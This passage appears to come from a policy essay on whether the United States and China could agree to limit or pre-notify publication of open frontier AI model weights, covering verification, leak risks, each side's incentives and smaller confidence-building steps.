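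Punishment can therefore only deter the next breach. The other side might suspend chip licences or trade benefits, but it could not credibly threaten to publish a dangerous model of its own, because that would make everyone worse off. Because punishment cannot undo a release, most of the checking would have to happen beforehand, inside the companies. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had secured a model's weights during the waiting period and logged everyone who accessed them.

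A government that wanted to cheat could claim that someone had stolen the weights. This would be hard to disprove, because real leaks happen. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A joint rule would have to hold developers responsible for leaks as well as deliberate releases, or a leak would become the easiest way around it. A state could also pass weights privately to an ally or a hacking group. The rule would provide no way to detect that, though it would still keep the weights from everyone else.

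### What each side would gain and lose

A limit on publishing weights would currently hurt China more than the United States. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek win foreign customers by publishing their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. If the Chinese companies had to delay or stop publishing, the American companies would face less competition from cheap models and give up nothing. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that such a safety rule protected American market power. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, had a similar suspicion about the complaints over distillation.

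Recent American measures add grounds for that suspicion. BigGo Finance points out that Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) notes that Washington told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, although Microsoft had been offering a DeepSeek model to its own customers. Global Times is a state newspaper and not a neutral source, but both facts are true, and a Chinese reader could easily see them as commercial policy.

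China would also benefit from a limit. Chinese banks and power companies run software with flaws like everyone else's, and a hacker can use a Chinese model to attack them. The limit would also apply to American open models, which Washington may soon subsidise. Beijing might accept it if closed American models above the threshold had to pass the same tests before release, since the burden would then fall on both countries' leading companies. Beijing might also ask for chips in return, which Washington would find much harder to grant.

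An agreement would mainly benefit Washington by making its own holds effective for longer. Refusing to approve a model now protects the public for four to seven months, and that protection could last as long as the agreement did. American officials would worry that China would sign and then evade the limits, and they could cite the alleged fake accounts used for distillation and the Blackwell chips in Shanghai. Both cases involved hidden activity, while an open release by a Chinese company would be public at once, so they are weaker evidence about open releases than they seem. They are more relevant to secret transfers and staged leaks.

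In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, hostility between rivals makes them take more risks, so an agreement that reduced hostility could improve safety even if it left the American lead unchanged. But an agreement that collapsed amid accusations of cheating might increase hostility and make both sides take more risks, which gives them another reason to hesitate.

### Smaller steps

Prior notice would be much easier to agree on than a limit. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, without restricting the launches. Under a similar AI agreement, each government would warn the other before a developer in its country published a model above a stated level of capability. China's commerce ministry already requires companies to register some releases in advance, so the Chinese government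 would often know about a release beforehand. The US government would need to collect the same information about American open models, which the August framework exempts.

Advance notice of a release would give defenders more time to prepare, though it would not keep any model from attackers. It could be sent through the incident channel, which would give officials a routine reason to use that channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, call for regular contact between the two governments before an emergency forces it on them.

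The two countries could also move towards a limit without a treaty. Each could add a test of dangerous capabilities to an existing process and announce that it would enforce the result only while the other did the same. China would make the automatic licence for open releases depend on the test. The United States would have to end the exemption for open models, since it can hardly ask China to restrict releases that it allows American companies to make.
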